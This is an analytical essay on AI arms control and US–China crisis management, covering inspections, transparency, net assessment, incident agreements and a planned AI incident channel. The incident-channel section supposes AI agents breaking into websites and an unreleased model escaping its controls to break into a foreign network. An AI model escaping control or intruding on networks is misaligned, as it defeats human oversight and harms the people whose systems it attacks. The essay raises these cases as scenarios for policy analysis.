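A currently has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and fighting would bring it losses worth a tenth of the prize. The deal gives A half the prize, so A will keep the deal as long as its chance of winning stays below 60 percent. Adequate inspections require 40 more points of detection. If every ten of those points also add one point to A's chance of winning, that chance rises to 54 percent and the deal holds. If they add three points, it rises to 62 percent and A would do better to attack. B could prevent this by offering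 A a larger share, but B would then have less of the prize because it allowed inspections.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms rivalries that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Although it had no weapons programme to hide, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own.

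Proving a military capability without compromising it is probably harder with software than with hardware. An inspector with full access to a model might leave with a copy of it, which a foreign officer touring a warship could not do. An inspector who learned how a targeting model fails could also help design decoys against it. The most convincing proof of a military AI capability could therefore do the most damage to it, and the proof might go out of date with the next software update.

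Engineers might reduce the problem by building devices that confirm one fact, such as how much computing a training run used, without exposing the model. In the example, a good device could cut A's gain from three points to one. But both governments would have to trust the device, and at least one would worry about who built it.

AI's civilian uses also make arms control harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation, since states want to limit the weapons without losing the civilian benefits. Vaynman and Volpe's later chapter in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI often work in the same way and are used throughout the economy, so inspecting one would expose secrets about the other.

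Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with verifiable watermarks or separate hardware. Joining could give companies access to government contracts and profitable markets. But the cartel would work only if its members could detect military systems that lacked the required mark, and a government planning a surprise would have a strong reason to leave it off.

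States can also withdraw from transparency arrangements when relations deteriorate. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits several Cold War and later treaties with making the security environment more predictable. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency arrangements of one of these treaties, New START. Inspections of AI could likewise stop when each side most needed to know what the other was doing.

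### Would faster progress make the balance clearer?

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could reduce the risk of miscalculation by shortening the period before artificial general intelligence arrives. She considers this the most dangerous time, when governments know that something powerful is coming but not how close their rivals are to it. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other.

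Kreps assumes that rivals could observe one another's progress through published evaluations, model disclosures and the scale of computing. She also expects advanced AI to help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Governments would keep their own systems but could agree on common ways to stress-test them and present the results, to make their forecasts more alike.

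Such forecasts could help even if they were inaccurate, because two states that agree on a mistaken estimate can still reach a deal. The exception is when they share the pre-1914 belief that whoever attacks first will win.

Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, objects that fast competition leads companies to cut corners on safety. He notes that companies used to hold some models back for months, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks to examine a model. He attributes part of this change to more mature testing procedures. He also thinks security at the leading companies is too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing their models.

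Shortening a dangerous period does not make it safer if the annual risk of war rises enough. A 1 percent annual risk adds up to about 18 percent over twenty years, and a 4 percent annual risk reaches almost the same total in five. Powell's condition for preventive war gives a reason to expect the annual risk to rise, since faster progress could mean larger shifts in power each year.

Kreps's argument depends more on transparency than on speed. Rivals who can follow each other's progress can do so whether it is fast or slow, but without transparency, faster progress gives analysts less time to work out what has changed. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could end up at a disadvantage, but she hopes both would accept small, verifiable steps to avoid a catastrophe.

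A strong state could also try to make its intentions clearer while keeping its capabilities secret. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations. This might reduce a rival's reason for a preventive attack even if the rival overrated American AI. But the commitment problem remains, because a promise made today would have to bind future American leaders.

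### Analysing the same evidence better

According to the CIA, American intelligence did not formally compare American and Soviet forces during the missile gap. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which Andrew Marshall ran until 2015, was founded in 1973 to make such comparisons and to look years ahead. A similar office could assess how a rival's AI would perform against countermeasures and whether an advantage in AI models would last despite slow procurement. Its independence matters because the military services that buy weapons have an interest in its conclusions.

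In March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office closed and its staff reassigned. He also called for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's priorities, so he was not simply giving up net assessment. Critics such as Senator Charles Grassley had accused the office of wasting money on outside research. A rebuilt office could do the job for less money, but if it had to support priorities already chosen, it would be prone to the error Jervis described, in which the policy determines the estimate.

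Competing teams can also challenge a comfortable assumption. One team could argue that China is hiding its best military AI and another that China is exaggerating, with both using the same evidence. This takes analysts' time, and it can produce bad estimates if the organisers choose people for their opinions. In 1976 the CIA gave secret evidence to a panel of outside experts known as Team B, most of whom were already pessimistic about Soviet aims. The panel found no proof that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that it might have deployed one anyway. It also forecast that the Soviet Union would have about twice as many Backfire bombers in 1984 as it actually had.

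Team B was right to question the CIA's assumptions, but when it treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment, nothing could prove it wrong. Teams that assess AI would face the same temptation because much of the evidence is missing. One safeguard would be to make each team say in advance what it would expect to see if it were wrong.

Stating probabilities as numbers can prevent some misunderstandings between analysts and leaders. In 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, meant a chance of about 65 percent, but when he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Leaders also need to know how good the evidence is, so analysts should state their confidence in it separately.

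Some evidence suggests that analysts can give reliable probabilities. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) compared more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with actual outcomes and found them well calibrated, though slightly too cautious. But analysts may be unable to check their estimates of how a rival's AI would perform in battle until a war begins, so they get little of the feedback that would improve those estimates.

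The ship case suggests a simpler precaution: when analysts use software to help write an intelligence report, they could link each important claim to its original document and record which model they used and what they asked it. A reader could then have opened the cargo manifest before anyone planned a boarding. The record would also show if three agencies agreed because they had all used the same model.

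Checking a report with 30 claims would take five hours at ten minutes a claim, but officers could start with the one or two claims on which the decision depends. Links to sources can also create false confidence, because a linked document may be real but not support the claim, so somebody still has to read it.

### Rules for accidents between armed forces

Any analyst will miss some errors, so governments also need ways to limit the consequences. One option is confidence-building measures, such as information-sharing, inspections, rules for military operations and limits on readiness. These tend to be less formal than arms control treaties and depend on a shared interest in avoiding an unintended war.

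American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other in the 1960s, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons, and to signal their manoeuvres. They also met every year to discuss complaints.

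By one American count, serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty a year in the early 1980s. Better relations cannot easily explain the drop, because relations were terrible in the early 1980s. But the count does not show that the drop prevented a war. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, judges that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". It did not stop deliberate acts. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right to sail there.

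The agreement regulated how ships behaved and did not require either navy to reveal what its ships could do. This may be why it avoided the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Horowitz proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, under which governments would share information about them and notify each other when they deploy them. If a drone then fired by mistake, the other side would have some reason to consider a malfunction. Advance notice should also be more believable than a later excuse, since a government planning an attack would usually want to avoid drawing attention to its drones. However, a state could use notices of routine drone deployments to disguise its preparations for an attack, as Egypt did with military exercises before it attacked Israel in October 1973.

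Horowitz thinks such an agreement would work best in peacetime. Nobody can see from outside how autonomous a drone is, so its owner could lie about it. Information about safety may also help a rival make its own weapons more reliable and therefore more effective. He would prefer to share practices that improve safety without improving capability, but acknowledges it is unclear how this could work technically.

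The United States and China already have a forum on maritime incidents that could take up the subject. The Global Times article *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* reports that their armed forces met in November 2026 to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month. These contacts are valuable but fragile. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

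### Promises to keep humans in control

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, sets out broader norms, including careful testing, training for users and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. According to Horowitz, 60 countries have endorsed it. A government gives up little by joining, because the declaration is not legally binding and nobody verifies compliance. China and Russia have not endorsed it, so it helps least in the rivalries where misjudgment would be most dangerous.

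In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a useful statement from two rivals, who gave up little military advantage by making it, since few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine. But neither side can inspect the other's command system. Horowitz points out that the countries most tempted to automate retaliation may be unwilling to make such a promise.

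Presidents Trump and Xi seem to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The two governments could therefore disagree about which operations are major and what counts as involvement.

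Even with a clear and verified promise of this kind, many errors would remain. Petrov controlled what he reported, but he still had to judge a false alarm in minutes. Humans also planned the boarding of the Chinese ship. Keeping people in charge helps only if they have the time, information and confidence to reject a machine's answer.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of talks in November.

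Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in November that the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still establishing the incident channel. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives 27 November as the date for the next round.

Governments first have to decide which AI incidents to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would make important warnings hard to pick out from trivial ones, but a high one might delay a warning until the damage was obvious.

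A hotline would be of little use if the officials on either end learned about an incident from the news, so both governments also need to hear about incidents directly. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share supervision of them.

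A warning can also reveal a capability. If the United States told China that an unreleased model had escaped its controls and broken into a Chinese network, China would learn what the model could do. The American government might therefore delay the warning or leave out the details that would make its explanation believable.

Al Bayan summarises a proposal from the American magazine *The National Interest* that would help with some of this. The two countries would agree in advance on what terms such as "loss of control" mean and which incidents require immediate notice. Military officers and technical experts would join diplomats in the channel. An engineer could ask for logs showing whether an incident resulted from a malfunction or an order, although the other side might refuse to provide them.

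Earlier hotlines give some reason for hope. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate. Nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have interpreted the flights without that message, but Johnson gave them an innocent explanation while the aircraft were still in the air. In February 2023, by contrast, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

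In the ship case, the Americans could have used a channel to ask China about the cargo before they sent aircraft. China would have denied that the ship carried nuclear parts whether or not it did, so its denial alone would not have settled much. In 1993, the United States did not accept China's denials about the *Yinhe*, and only a search of the ship's cargo settled the dispute.
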